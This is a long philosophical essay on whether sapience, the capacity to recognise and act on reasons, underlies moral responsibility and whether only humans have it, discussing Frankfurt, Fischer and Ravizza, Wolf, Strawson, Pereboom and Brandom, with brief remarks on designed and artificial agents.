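# Sapience as the basis of moral agency and moral responsibility, and whether only humans have it

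## What do sapience, moral agency and moral responsibility mean?

Sapience is the capacity to be aware of oneself and to recognise reasons, weigh them and act on them. Many philosophers think a being needs sapience to be morally responsible, meaning that it can be a fitting target of praise or blame for what it does. Another common view is that only humans have sapience. If both views are right, only people can deserve blame, so a dog or a computer program cannot, however much harm it causes. Both views have critics, and some of the disagreements arise because philosophers use the terms in more than one way.

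Suppose a neighbour's front window breaks on four different days. First a storm drives a branch through it, then a dog chasing a cat crashes into it, then a four-year-old throws a stone at it to hear the noise, and finally a man throws a stone at it because he is angry about a parking space. The repair bill is the same each time, but most people would blame the man and nobody would blame the storm. People might scold the dog or the child, but mostly to train them, and most would find it odd if the neighbour still resented the dog a year later.

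### Causing a thing, deserving blame for it, paying for it

Whatever caused the break in each case has what philosophers call causal responsibility for it, and the storm has this as fully as the man does. Moral responsibility requires more. As a first approximation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes an agent as morally responsible for an act when the agent has certain capacities and the act results in the right way from using them. Normal adults may have these capacities, but philosophers generally think animals and very young children lack them.

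Adults can also cause harm without deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. Similarly, a man who shuts his own front door and shakes loose a cracked pane next door is not to blame for the glass, even though he is a responsible agent, meaning the sort of creature that can be responsible for things. The dispute over sapience is about what a creature needs to be a responsible agent, so that it makes sense to ask whether it is to blame for something in particular.

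The word "responsibility" has other everyday meanings that are easy to confuse with moral responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets aside responsibility as a virtue (a "very responsible child") and as a role or duty. The four-year-old's parents were responsible for watching him that afternoon in the sense that it was their duty, but whether they are to blame for the window is a separate question.

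Legal liability is different from moral responsibility. A person is liable when a legal system can make her pay or punish her. Under strict liability, a court ignores the defendant's state of mind, so it might make the dog's owner pay for the window even though she was at work and had shut the gate. This doesn't imply that she deserves blame. A man who humiliates a friend at dinner, by contrast, may deserve a good deal of blame but owe nothing in law. A legislature could make dogs liable by letting courts fine them, without making them any more blameworthy.

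We can also sort the four causes by whether they are moral agents or moral patients. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and so can have duties. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe duties, whether or not it has any itself. The man is both, and the storm is neither. The dog is a patient because it is wrong to kick it for fun, but it has no duty to avoid breaking the window. The child is certainly a patient and perhaps, at four, beginning to be an agent.

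### Sentience and sapience

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky define sentience as the capacity for phenomenal experience, "such as the capacity to feel pain and suffer". They define sapience as "a set of capacities associated with higher intelligence", including self-awareness and being a reason-responsive agent.

They define sentience broadly, as having any phenomenal consciousness, so a creature is sentient if there is something it is like to be that creature. Other writers usually use "sentience" only for the part of experience that feels good or bad. A creature that saw colours but never felt pleasure or pain would be sentient only on the broad definition.

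The definition of sapience is loose, probably on purpose. It gives examples of capacities but no test, and a creature could have some of these capacities and lack others. The one that matters most for blame is responsiveness to reasons. A being is responsive to reasons when it can recognise what counts for and against an act, and would act differently if the reasons were different. The angry man would presumably have put the stone down if he had seen a baby asleep behind the glass, whereas the branch would have flown in regardless. The dog is harder to place. It might well have stopped if its owner had shouted, but people disagree about whether that would be a response to a reason or only to a noise.

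Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew this distinction to answer a different question, which was when a machine would have moral status. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, they take a being to have moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that, for its own sake, there are things we may not do to it. They report a common view that many animals have felt experience and therefore some moral status, but that only humans have sapience, which gives them a higher status. On this view, a machine that could feel and had sapience like that of a normal adult would have the same full moral status as a human.

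All of this is about ranking moral patients. The chapter discusses blame separately, where the two ask who takes the blame when an AI system fails at its task. They mention the programmers and the end-users, and warn that an official whose career is at stake would much prefer to blame the machine. They don't appeal to sapience in that passage.

The status claim is that sapience gives human beings a higher moral status than other animals. The responsibility claim is that sapience makes human beings fitting targets of blame, and that nothing else is a fitting target. Either claim could be true without the other.

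In a note, Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves describe a way to reject only the status claim. One can deny that moral status comes in degrees, and hold that it is better to save a human than a bird only because the human has more at stake in going on living. Someone who holds this view gives humans no higher moral status, but can still think that a man who smashes a window deserves blame and that a bird that flies into it does not.

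Sceptics about moral responsibility show how the status claim could be true without the responsibility claim. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes several. Derk Pereboom argues that the kind of free will needed for deserved blame is impossible whether or not the past and the laws of nature fix every event. Neil Levy argues that luck shapes people's characters and circumstances so thoroughly that no difference between people could make one deserve worse treatment than another. A sceptic of either sort may grant that sapience gives human beings a higher moral status than birds, but she denies that it makes anyone blameworthy. She can still accept that nothing without sapience deserves blame, but only trivially, because she thinks nothing deserves blame.

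Evidence that an animal suffers is not evidence that it is morally responsible. Proof that pigs suffer more than farmers had supposed would strengthen people's duties to pigs, but it would not be a reason to start blaming the pigs.

### Two uses of "sapience", and one species name

Bostrom and Yudkowsky define sapience in psychological terms, by whether a creature is aware of itself and responds to reasons. A second use of the word comes from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Sellars used the phrase "space of reasons" for the relations of justification a claim must stand in to count as knowledge. Building on Sellars, Brandom ties sapience to taking part in a social practice of giving reasons and asking others for theirs.

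The psychological and social senses of "sapient" usually apply to the same people, but they need not. For example, a castaway who grew up alone and without a language might see that a branch is rotten, decide not to climb out on it, and take a longer route. If she is also aware of herself, she is sapient in the psychological sense but not in the social sense, because she has never made a claim that anybody could challenge.

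Which sense of sapience we use determines what evidence we would look for in an animal or a machine. Experiments on choice and self-recognition are relevant to the psychological sense. For the social sense, we would need to know whether the creature can make a claim, defend it against objections and withdraw it if the defence fails. The neighbour can ask the angry man why he threw the stone and then dispute his answer. The dog can't give an answer, and some philosophers conclude that it can respond to people but never be answerable to them. The four-year-old can say that he wanted to hear the noise, but he may struggle with further questions. The psychological sense is the better starting point, because a definition that required language would exclude dogs without any study of their abilities.

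The species name *Homo sapiens* doesn't support either sense. Carl Linnaeus coined it in the eighteenth century from the Latin for "wise", but a species name marks a biological group, and its members belong to it from birth. Newborns are *Homo sapiens*, yet Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that they fail the criteria for sapience, while great apes might have some elements of it. The same passage mentions a proposal that would include newborns, on which belonging to a kind that normally has sapience might be enough for moral status. That may be right about status, but it would be a very strange rule about blame, since nobody thinks that what adults can do makes a baby guilty of pulling over a lamp.

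### Three senses of responsibility

Saying that the man is morally responsible for the window can still mean several things. The philosopher Gary Watson described two "faces" of responsibility, which Levy restates in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it when others may fairly sanction her for it. David Shoemaker argued for a third sense, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and later treated all three more fully in a book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Talbert's (2016) review of the book, published under the same title, explains how the three senses are related.

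The man's act of throwing the stone is attributable to him if it shows something about his character, here his spite, and the fitting response is disdain. He is answerable for it if the neighbour can sensibly ask for his reasons. On Shoemaker's account, that means asking why he threw the stone instead of, say, ringing the doorbell, so he must also be able to see the facts against throwing it as reasons. The fitting response to a poor answer is disapproval. He is accountable for the act if resentment is fitting. Shoemaker understands resentment as including a demand that the man acknowledge what he has done to somebody, so it makes sense only if he can understand and meet that demand, which takes some capacity for empathy.

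All three are present in an ordinary adult. Suppose, though, that the man is a psychopath who threw the stone because he enjoys frightening people. His cruelty is his own, and disdain for it is fitting, so the act is attributable to him. But he has great difficulty seeing other people's interests as reasons, so it is pointless to ask why he did not give more weight to the neighbour's fear, or to demand that he feel what he has done. Shoemaker concludes that the man is neither answerable nor accountable. He thinks answerability and accountability can also occur separately. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may judge badly and still be able to feel what she has done to someone, which would make her accountable without being answerable. Some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum, he suggests, may be answerable without being accountable.

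Talbert doubts that the psychopath escapes blame. People stay angry at a hardened Mafioso who will never listen, and at the dead. So anger at unjustifiable cruelty by another intelligent being may not always depend on any reply. If such anger counts as blame, a being needs less to deserve blame than Shoemaker supposes.

Angela Smith (2012) denies that there are three senses. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, she argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her account, a person is responsible for something if others could in principle demand that she justify it. Such a demand makes sense only for what reflects her judgments about reasons, which excludes things like her height.

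Shoemaker describes the mother of a serial killer who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. He thinks her care reflects something about her, even though she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith replies that the mother probably does have reasons, based on the years she and her son shared, and would not feel such care for a son she had given up at birth. Smith concedes that neither she nor Shoemaker can prove the point. Her better argument is that if whatever explains a person's motives were enough for responsibility, then obsessive-compulsive disorder would be enough, and people do not treat it that way. For example, someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital takes the word back after learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder.

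Smith argues that accountability is not a separate sense of responsibility, using Shoemaker's example of a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George ignores Martha's hints and brings her carnations, which she dislikes, every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, he has been having affairs, and she goes after him with a golf club. Shoemaker thinks the stories involve different kinds of responsibility, while Smith thinks they involve the same kind but that the affairs are a much more serious failure. Smith adds a version in which Martha finally loses her temper over the carnations. Nothing about George has changed, so Martha's anger cannot have turned him from answerable into accountable. This argument is persuasive if answerability and accountability differ only in how other people react. It is weaker against the account in Shoemaker's later book, where being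 accountable depends on the person's own capacity for empathy.

People can also be answerable for things they did not do themselves. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue for "strict moral answerability" when people hand their work to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. On this view, a person has to answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. By the same reasoning, the dog's owner may owe the neighbour an explanation even if she was not careless with the gate.

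The three senses of responsibility require different amounts of sapience. Attributability requires a character, made up of cares and commitments, and Talbert notes that animals and very young children may lack even that in the relevant sense. Answerability adds the ability to compare reasons, and on Shoemaker's view accountability adds the ability to take up another person's point of view. The claim that only sapient beings deserve blame is mainly about accountability, since resentment and sanctions belong to that sense. If Smith is right, though, responsibility as a whole depends on whether a being can judge reasons and so be open to demands to justify itself, which is nearly what sapience means in the psychological sense.

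## Why would the capacity to respond to reasons make a being responsible?

Most people accept two excuses. Someone who breaks a window can say that she couldn't help it or that she didn't know, and if that is true, and not her own fault, we usually stop blaming her. The argument from sapience to responsibility builds on these excuses:

1. It is fair to blame an agent for an act only if the agent controlled the act and could have known that it was wrong.
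2. An agent controls an act, in the sense that matters for blame, only if it can act on reasons for and against the act.
3. An agent can know that an act is wrong only if it can recognise the reasons against the act and weigh them.
4. Sapience is the capacity to recognise reasons, weigh them and act on them.
5. So it is fair to blame an agent only if the agent is sapient.

This makes sapience necessary for responsibility. On a stronger version of the argument, sapience is also sufficient:

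6. It is fair to blame any sapient agent for a wrong act that it controlled and could have known to be wrong, whatever else is true of the agent.

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* helps explain how everyday excuses lead to a claim about which kinds of creature can be responsible. Suppose someone treads on your hand. "He didn't realise" and "He's only a child" are both excuses, but you could still resent the man who didn't realise if he trod on your hand deliberately next week. Resenting a small child is always out of place, because he can't yet understand what he is doing to you. If ignorance excuses the man on one occasion, then a creature that could never have known better is excused on every occasion.

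The first premise needs a small change so that "controlled" includes control that the agent had earlier and gave up. A driver who is too drunk to brake has no control over the car when he hits a cyclist, but we still blame him because he had control when he ordered his fourth drink.

The second premise is less obvious, because a thermostat controls the temperature of a room and a dog controls its legs, apparently without needing reasons. But when we blame a man for throwing a stone, we think he should have refrained because of what it would do to his neighbour. If no fact about the neighbour or anyone else could have affected what he did, it is hard to see how he could have refrained for that reason. Blame therefore requires the ability to control what one does in response to reasons.

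A critic of the third premise might point out that a four-year-old can know that stealing is wrong because her mother told her so. But if all she understands by "wrong" is that her mother will be cross, she knows very little about stealing, even though she can repeat the rule.

The fourth premise leaves out self-awareness, which is also part of sapience, and the excuses about control and knowledge make no reference to the self. So the argument shows at most that one part of sapience is necessary. Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a reason to add self-awareness.

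### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want the craving to move him to take the drug, and might arrange things so that he couldn't.

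A man who wants to have the desire to concentrate on his work usually also wants that desire to be the one that gets him to his desk. Frankfurt calls this second want a second-order volition. He thinks that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person, and he calls a creature without them a "wanton". He counts all very young children, and all non-human animals that have desires, as wantons.

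Frankfurt allows that a wanton could reason very well about how to get what it wants. To show what it lacks, he describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always fails. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may also feel pulled both ways, and may plan carefully to get his next dose, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and would do what he could to strengthen the craving if it began to fade.

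Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have resisted it. The craving moves him partly because he is addicted, but also because he wants it to. If this is right, a person can be responsible for an act he could not have avoided.

Self-awareness matters on this view, because a being can't side with a desire or disown it without being aware of having it. It also follows that cleverness at getting things is not the part of sapience that makes a being responsible. Kant and Christine Korsgaard likewise thought that the ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it sets people apart.

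One difficulty is that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so we can ask why it should represent what the person really wants any better than his other desires do. Perhaps he has a third-order desire to be rid of it. Frankfurt replies that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. That explains how the series of higher-order desires might stop, but not why a commitment should count for more than a craving. Gary Watson's "Free Agency" (1975) appeals to values instead. On his view, an act is unfree when a person's own motives prevent him from doing what he most values, which is different from what he most strongly desires.

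Another difficulty is that people often act without consulting their second-order volitions. The angry man who threw the stone probably never considered whether he wanted his anger to move him, but we still blame him. Frankfurt himself says that adults sometimes act wantonly. So to fit the way we blame people, his theory must require only that the agent can form second-order volitions, not that one lies behind every blameworthy act.

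Frankfurt also puts no limit on the grounds for a second-order volition. A person may form one on a whim, and it need not concern morality. So we can use his theory to judge whether a desire is the agent's own, but not whether the agent could have seen anything wrong with acting on it.

### The clerk and the till

In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) give an influential account of the control that responsibility requires, which they call guidance control. An agent has guidance control of an act when the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. By "mechanism" they mean the process that led to the act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving.

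They test the mechanism rather than the whole person because of cases like this one. A shop clerk decides to take money from the till. Unknown to him, a hypnotist would have made him take it if he had wavered. He doesn't waver, so the hypnotist does nothing. The clerk could not have avoided taking the money, but he still seems blameworthy because his own deliberation led him to take it. So we should ask how that deliberation would have responded to other reasons if the hypnotist had not been there.

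Responding to reasons takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn them into choices and acts. It is hard to say how much of each a person needs to be responsible. If we required that a person would refrain whenever he had sufficient reason to, a thief who knew he had sufficient reason not to steal would not be responsible, because he stole anyway. If we required only one possible situation in which he would refrain for a good reason, we would have to include people whose responses to reasons make no sense. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) gives the example of someone who sees that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket but cannot see that $6 million is too much.

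Fischer and Ravizza solve this by requiring more receptivity than reactivity. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral ones. But the same mechanism needs to lead the agent to refrain for a good reason in only one possible situation. They accept one because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

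Suppose the clerk, this time without being hypnotised, takes £50 from the till after closing to pay for a night out. In the table, we keep his way of deciding the same and vary the reason for leaving the money alone. The first row gives the reason he actually had. The last two columns are for a compulsive thief and a three-year-old at the same till.

| Reason to leave the money | Clerk | Compulsive thief | Three-year-old |
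|---|---|---|---|
| It belongs to the shop's owner (the actual case) | Recognises the reason; takes the money | Recognises the reason; takes the money | Doesn't recognise the reason; takes the money |
| A colleague will have to repay it from her wages | Recognises the reason; takes the money | Recognises the reason; takes the money | Doesn't recognise the reason; takes the money |
| It is a collection for a customer's funeral | Recognises the reason; leaves the money | Recognises the reason; takes the money | Doesn't recognise the reason; takes the money |
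| The manager is standing beside the till | Recognises the reason; leaves the money | Recognises the reason; takes the money | Recognises the reason; leaves the money |
| Regular customers will trust the shop less | Doesn't recognise the reason; takes the money | Recognises the reason; takes the money | Doesn't recognise the reason; takes the money |

The clerk recognises four of the five reasons, and three of those are moral. The one he misses fits an understandable pattern, since he notices harm to particular people and trouble for himself but never thinks about the shop's reputation. He acts on two of the reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza's account requires only one. So on their account he has the control he needs to be responsible for taking the £50, even though the owner's claim to the money didn't stop him.

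The compulsive thief recognises more reasons than the clerk, but none of them affects his behaviour, even when the manager is beside him. He lacks control, so he isn't responsible for taking the money, though he might be responsible for never having sought treatment. The child has some control, because she stops when an adult is watching. But that is the only reason she recognises, and it isn't a moral one. The thief and the child each lack one thing the argument's first premise requires.

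Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the person's own, a condition the table doesn't cover. They think that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. A child learns that her choices change things in the world, and accepts that other people may fairly be angry or grateful about what she chooses. She has to learn this from evidence, such as what happened after she hit her brother. Suppose a surgeon secretly gave the clerk a new way of making decisions last night. This morning the clerk may respond to reasons as well as anybody, but he has not yet taken responsibility for deciding in this new way, so he would not be responsible for what it leads him to do.

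The claim that reactivity is all of a piece is hard to believe. Many real compulsive thieves would presumably leave the money if the manager were standing there. If the claim were true, they could also have left it when they were alone. But a man may be able to resist a craving when he faces certain arrest and unable to resist it when the only reason against it is the owner's loss. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) also rejects the claim, because psychopathy suggests that reactivity has at least two separate parts. Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer himself has since argued that the theory does not need the claim.

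A better test would be whether the agent could have acted on a reason about as strong as the one he faced, though we would often be unable to tell. As Jonathan Glover observes in *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes*, it is much harder to establish that someone acted under an inner compulsion than that a robber was pointing a gun at him.

Receptivity also raises a problem. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see that yours is. He seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, which can't require perfect receptivity because nobody has it. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza might answer that such a strange blind spot means his pattern of responses is not understandable after all. But then he wouldn't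 be responsible for slapping another person, Jessica, either, even though he sees that her pain is a reason not to.

Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the agent must at least be able to recognise the actual reason against the act. This seems right, and it limits what the argument from sapience can show. A general capacity to respond to reasons makes a being the sort of thing that could be to blame, but whether it is to blame for a particular act depends on whether it could recognise and act on the reason against that act. A being that could understand what is wrong with lying but not what is wrong with causing pain might therefore be responsible for its lies but not for its cruelty.

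### JoJo and moral reasons

Tony is blind to one person's pain, but *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf, 1987) describes a man who is blind to moral reasons on a much larger scale. JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, grows up at his father's side and admires him. When he comes to power, he has people imprisoned, tortured and killed on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he reflects on his desires he approves of them, so by Frankfurt's standard he is a person with the will he wants. But Wolf thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to know that what he does is wrong. She concludes that responsibility also requires sanity, which she takes to include the ability to know ordinary facts and to tell right from wrong.

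If Wolf is right, self-awareness and skilful reasoning are not enough, because an agent could have both and still be unable to see the reasons against a cruel act. That would explain why Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise some moral reasons. If an agent's only reason not to take the money were the manager in the table, it would take the money whenever it was sure nobody could catch it. We might fear such an agent or lock the till, but it would not understand our complaint.

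Wolf relies on what she takes to be most people's intuition about JoJo, but David Faraci and David Shoemaker point out in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) that experimental data on people's intuitions do not seem to support her. Talbert, who doubts that psychopaths escape blame, could say that JoJo's contempt for his victims makes resentment fitting even if he could not know better.

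Wolf also accepts that slaveowners in the 1850s were less than fully responsible, because their society encouraged what they did. But a slaveowner could read what abolitionists wrote, hear enslaved people cry out and see them run away. It seems more likely that he preferred not to think about the wrong he was doing than that he was unable to understand it. Wolf's condition excuses only people who are unable to see what is wrong, and there may be fewer of them than her examples suggest. But if JoJo is one of them, it is hard to see what he could have done differently, and I think that is a good reason to keep the condition.

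### Strawson's regress

Suppose an agent recognises moral reasons, can act on them, and has taken ownership of how it makes decisions. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, uses what he calls the Basic Argument to argue that the agent still isn't truly responsible for anything.

According to this argument, the clerk took the money because he cares a lot about nights out and not enough about the owner. To be truly responsible for taking it, he would have to be truly responsible for being that way. That would require him to have chosen to become like that. But he could only have made that choice on the basis of values he already had, so he would have to have chosen those values too, on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on without end. In fact, his first values came from heredity and early experience, neither of which he chose.

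The Basic Argument doesn't depend on determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If chance helped to form the clerk's character, he didn't choose the chance events either.

Strawson thinks many people believe that sapience by itself makes them responsible. He imagines you on the steps of a shop with your last ten-pound note, about to buy a cake, when you see someone collecting for Oxfam. You are fully aware of the choice, and it seems obvious that what you do next is entirely up to you. He thinks this awareness can't make you truly responsible, because how your deliberation goes results from what you are already like.

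The best reply concerns the meaning of "truly responsible". Strawson means responsibility of a kind that would make it at least intelligible for someone to deserve eternal torment in hell. Compatibilists, who think that responsibility is consistent with determinism, can agree that nobody has this kind of responsibility. The shop's owner may think only that the clerk deserves her anger and owes her an apology and £50, and it is much less clear that he must have created himself for that to be true.

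Strawson answers that the stronger kind of responsibility is the one most people believe in. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation, so common sense is a poor basis for Strawson's argument. Wolf thinks that sanity can make a person responsible without self-creation. A sane person didn't make her first values, but she can see what is wrong with them and try to change them. Strawson therefore has a good case that no one deserves hell, but not yet a good case that no one owes an apology.

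### Pereboom's manipulated professor

Derk Pereboom's argument is harder to answer this way, because he denies that people deserve even ordinary blame. He tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In every story Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists propose: he approves of the desire he acts on, responds to reasons, and feels no compulsion.

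In the first story, neuroscientists interfere with Plum's brain as he deliberates, so that he reasons more selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly and then left him alone. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the last, he had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first story and that no difference between one story and the next is big enough to make him responsible. If so, he isn't responsible in the last story either. Demetriou explains in *The Soft-line Solution* that if Plum is excused because other people causally determined his thoughts, everyone in a deterministic world seems to have the same excuse.

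Philosophers who give a "soft-line" reply look for a difference that excuses the manipulated Plum but not the ordinary one. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when other people directly manipulate the process, the result is not an exercise of Plum's agency at all. Ordinary deterministic causes don't have this effect. Matheson (2015) says in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* that Demetriou's objection led Pereboom to weaken his argument considerably, but thinks Pereboom had no need to.

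The soft-line reply is convincing when the scientists interfere as Plum deliberates, but less so when they programmed him decades ago and have not touched him since. In that case the "hard-line" reply, which Michael McKenna defends in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), looks better. Its defenders agree that this Plum is no different from the rest of us in any way that matters, and conclude that he may be responsible too. Suppose we learned that scientists had set a colleague's temperament before he was born. He has since argued with his friends, changed his mind about some things and apologised for others. We would probably be horrified by the scientists but still resent him when he lied to us.

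The hard line conflicts with many people's feeling that Plum's programming excuses him, and Pereboom can fairly count this feeling as evidence for his view. But the feeling may come partly from noticing that somebody else is also to blame, which doesn't make Plum innocent.

### Agents with designed characters

The same questions arise about any agent whose character other people designed, whether by choosing genes, training a child or building a machine. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ who behaves in every way like a moral agent, and asks whether learning that TJ came from a laboratory should change our opinion. If Strawson or Pereboom is right, nobody deserves blame, including TJ. If both are wrong, being designed doesn't by itself excuse TJ, because nobody chooses the character they start with.

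TJ could still have an excuse, depending on how it was designed. If the designers go on steering TJ's decisions as TJ makes them, the decisions are arguably the designers'. If they made TJ unable to see that other people's suffering matters, TJ is in JoJo's position. Designers could also give TJ the belief that it is a fair target for anger, but on Fischer and Ravizza's account this would not be enough for ownership, because TJ would have to reach that belief from evidence about its own choices and their effects. A designed agent might therefore need something like a childhood before it could be responsible, even if it could reason well from the start.

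Blaming the agent would not clear its designers. Frankfurt distinguishes full from sole responsibility in a footnote about an addict whom someone else has deliberately addicted. He imagines two people who, unaware of each other, flick a light's two switches at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light's going on, but neither is solely responsible. Likewise, a designed agent and the people who designed it to steal could each be fully responsible for its theft.

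## Does sapience depend on language and on being answerable to others?

In the argument from sapience, responding to reasons is something an agent could do alone, as the castaway did when she avoided the rotten branch. Robert Brandom holds that responding to reasons, and therefore sapience, requires other people and a shared language. If he is right, sapience already includes a kind of responsibility, so it may not explain why only some beings are responsible.

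### The parrot that says "red"

Brandom took the idea from Wilfrid Sellars's essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), which is about knowledge rather than blame. Suppose a woman says she knows that there is a red car outside. As Sparrow and Flenady explain in *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Sellars thought that she is placing her claim in the space of reasons, so she must be able to justify it and can use it to support other claims. He denied that she is describing a state of her mind, in the way she might describe a headache.

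Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, separates two abilities that a report like hers requires. One is the ability to respond reliably to differences in the world. Even a lump of iron has this in a small way, because it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. A thermostat has it too, and so does a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom asks us to suppose that the parrot squawks this exactly when a person would say the same words.

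The other ability is applying a concept, which the parrot can't do. A person who says "That's red" can tell that the thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and that it would be red if it were scarlet. She may never have put any of this into words, but in practice she can tell what follows from her claim and what would count against it. The parrot can't infer anything from its squawk, although we can, as we can from the needle on a dial. Brandom therefore calls the parrot merely sentient and the person sapient. By "sentient" he means having the kind of awareness an animal has, whether or not it feels good or bad.

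Knowing what follows from a claim is still different from making the claim, and Brandom illustrates the difference with a story from Sellars. John works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lights, which make some blue ties seem green to him. When he discovers this, he stops saying that such a tie "is green" and says that it "looks green". He is still inclined to call the tie green, but he no longer vouches for that claim, so he isn't proved wrong when the customer takes the tie into daylight and finds that it is blue. Someone who says that the tie is green commits herself to the claim, and other people may ask her to justify it.

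### Keeping score on a copper coin

Brandom compares this practice to a game in which the players keep score on each other, tracking what each speaker has committed herself to and whether she is entitled to it. Suppose Ana hands Ben a coin and tells him it is copper all the way through.

| What happens | What Ben takes Ana to be committed to | Whether Ben thinks she is entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
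| Ana says that the coin is copper | It is copper, it conducts electricity, and it isn't aluminium | Yes, until something casts doubt on it |
| Ben asks how she knows, and she says that a coin dealer told her | The same | Yes, if he trusts the dealer |
| The coin sticks to a magnet, which copper doesn't do | The same | No |
| Ana takes back her claim | Nothing about copper | She needs a new reason if she still wants to say that the coin conducts |

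A coin cannot be both wholly copper and wholly aluminium. Ana can say that it is both, but she ought not to, and Ben is entitled to object if she does. Brandom thinks the meaning of a word like "copper" depends on rules of this kind, about what else a speaker who uses it must accept and what she must reject.

Ben's score for Ana may differ from the one she keeps for herself. If she never learned that copper conducts electricity, she won't think she has said anything about conductivity, but Ben can still hold her to a claim about conductivity because it follows from what she said. He can also take account of what she does. Sparrow and Flenady repeat Brandom's example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and says that the house is on fire. The child isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run, so she can't really mean what she says.

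A player's standing in the game depends on the other players too. On Brandom's account, someone who thinks of herself as a good chess player has that status only if the people she considers good at chess also consider her good at it.

### Does the argument go round in a circle?

When Ana said that the coin was copper, she took on a responsibility to give Ben a reason if he asked for one, and to withdraw the claim if she had none. Brandom thinks that nobody can make a claim without taking on this sort of responsibility, and that nothing is sapient unless it can make claims. But if sapient beings are by definition those that can be responsible for what they say, "only sapient beings are responsible" begins to look true by definition, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether a dog or a computer is responsible.

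One reply is that being responsible for a claim is different from being morally responsible. If Ana made an honest mistake, Ben can ask her to take back what she said, but he has no reason to resent her. He would have a reason if she had sold him the coin as copper knowing it was plated steel. So we can still ask, without circular reasoning, whether a being that answers for its claims can also deserve blame for its acts.

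Sparrow and Flenady would not accept this reply. Following Brandom, they argue that asserting something is an action and that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons. They point out that we criticise people for what they claim to know, that people feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, and that professions punish very bad errors of judgment. These examples show that people are sometimes to blame for their assertions, but not that only moral agents can make assertions. JoJo, the dictator's son who couldn't see anything wrong with torture, could surely say that a coin was copper, give his reasons, and change his mind when it stuck to a magnet. Someone even more blind to morality might not be to blame for any wrong he did, but could still defend such a claim.

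The circle is harder to escape on Angela Smith's account of responsibility, because she thinks that being responsible for anything means being open to a demand to justify it. On that view, Ana answers for her claim in the same sense that the angry man answers for the broken window. Even so, it makes sense to demand reasons from a being only if it already has certain abilities. Shouting at a thermostat for letting a room get cold would not make it answerable, because it can't recognise a reason or do anything differently because of one. The abilities required look very much like those in the psychological definition of sapience.

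If that is right, the argument from sapience isn't circular as long as it uses the psychological definition. Brandom would probably object that nothing can have those abilities without a language.

### Thought without words

Many philosophers have tied thinking to language. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, mentions Donald Davidson, who held that only creatures with language are rational, and Michael Dummett, who held that animals have at most "proto-thoughts". Dummett imagined a dog that stands its ground against one attacking dog but runs away from several. He thought we could never be justified in saying that such a dog has the concept of a number, partly because we have no words for exactly what it recognises.

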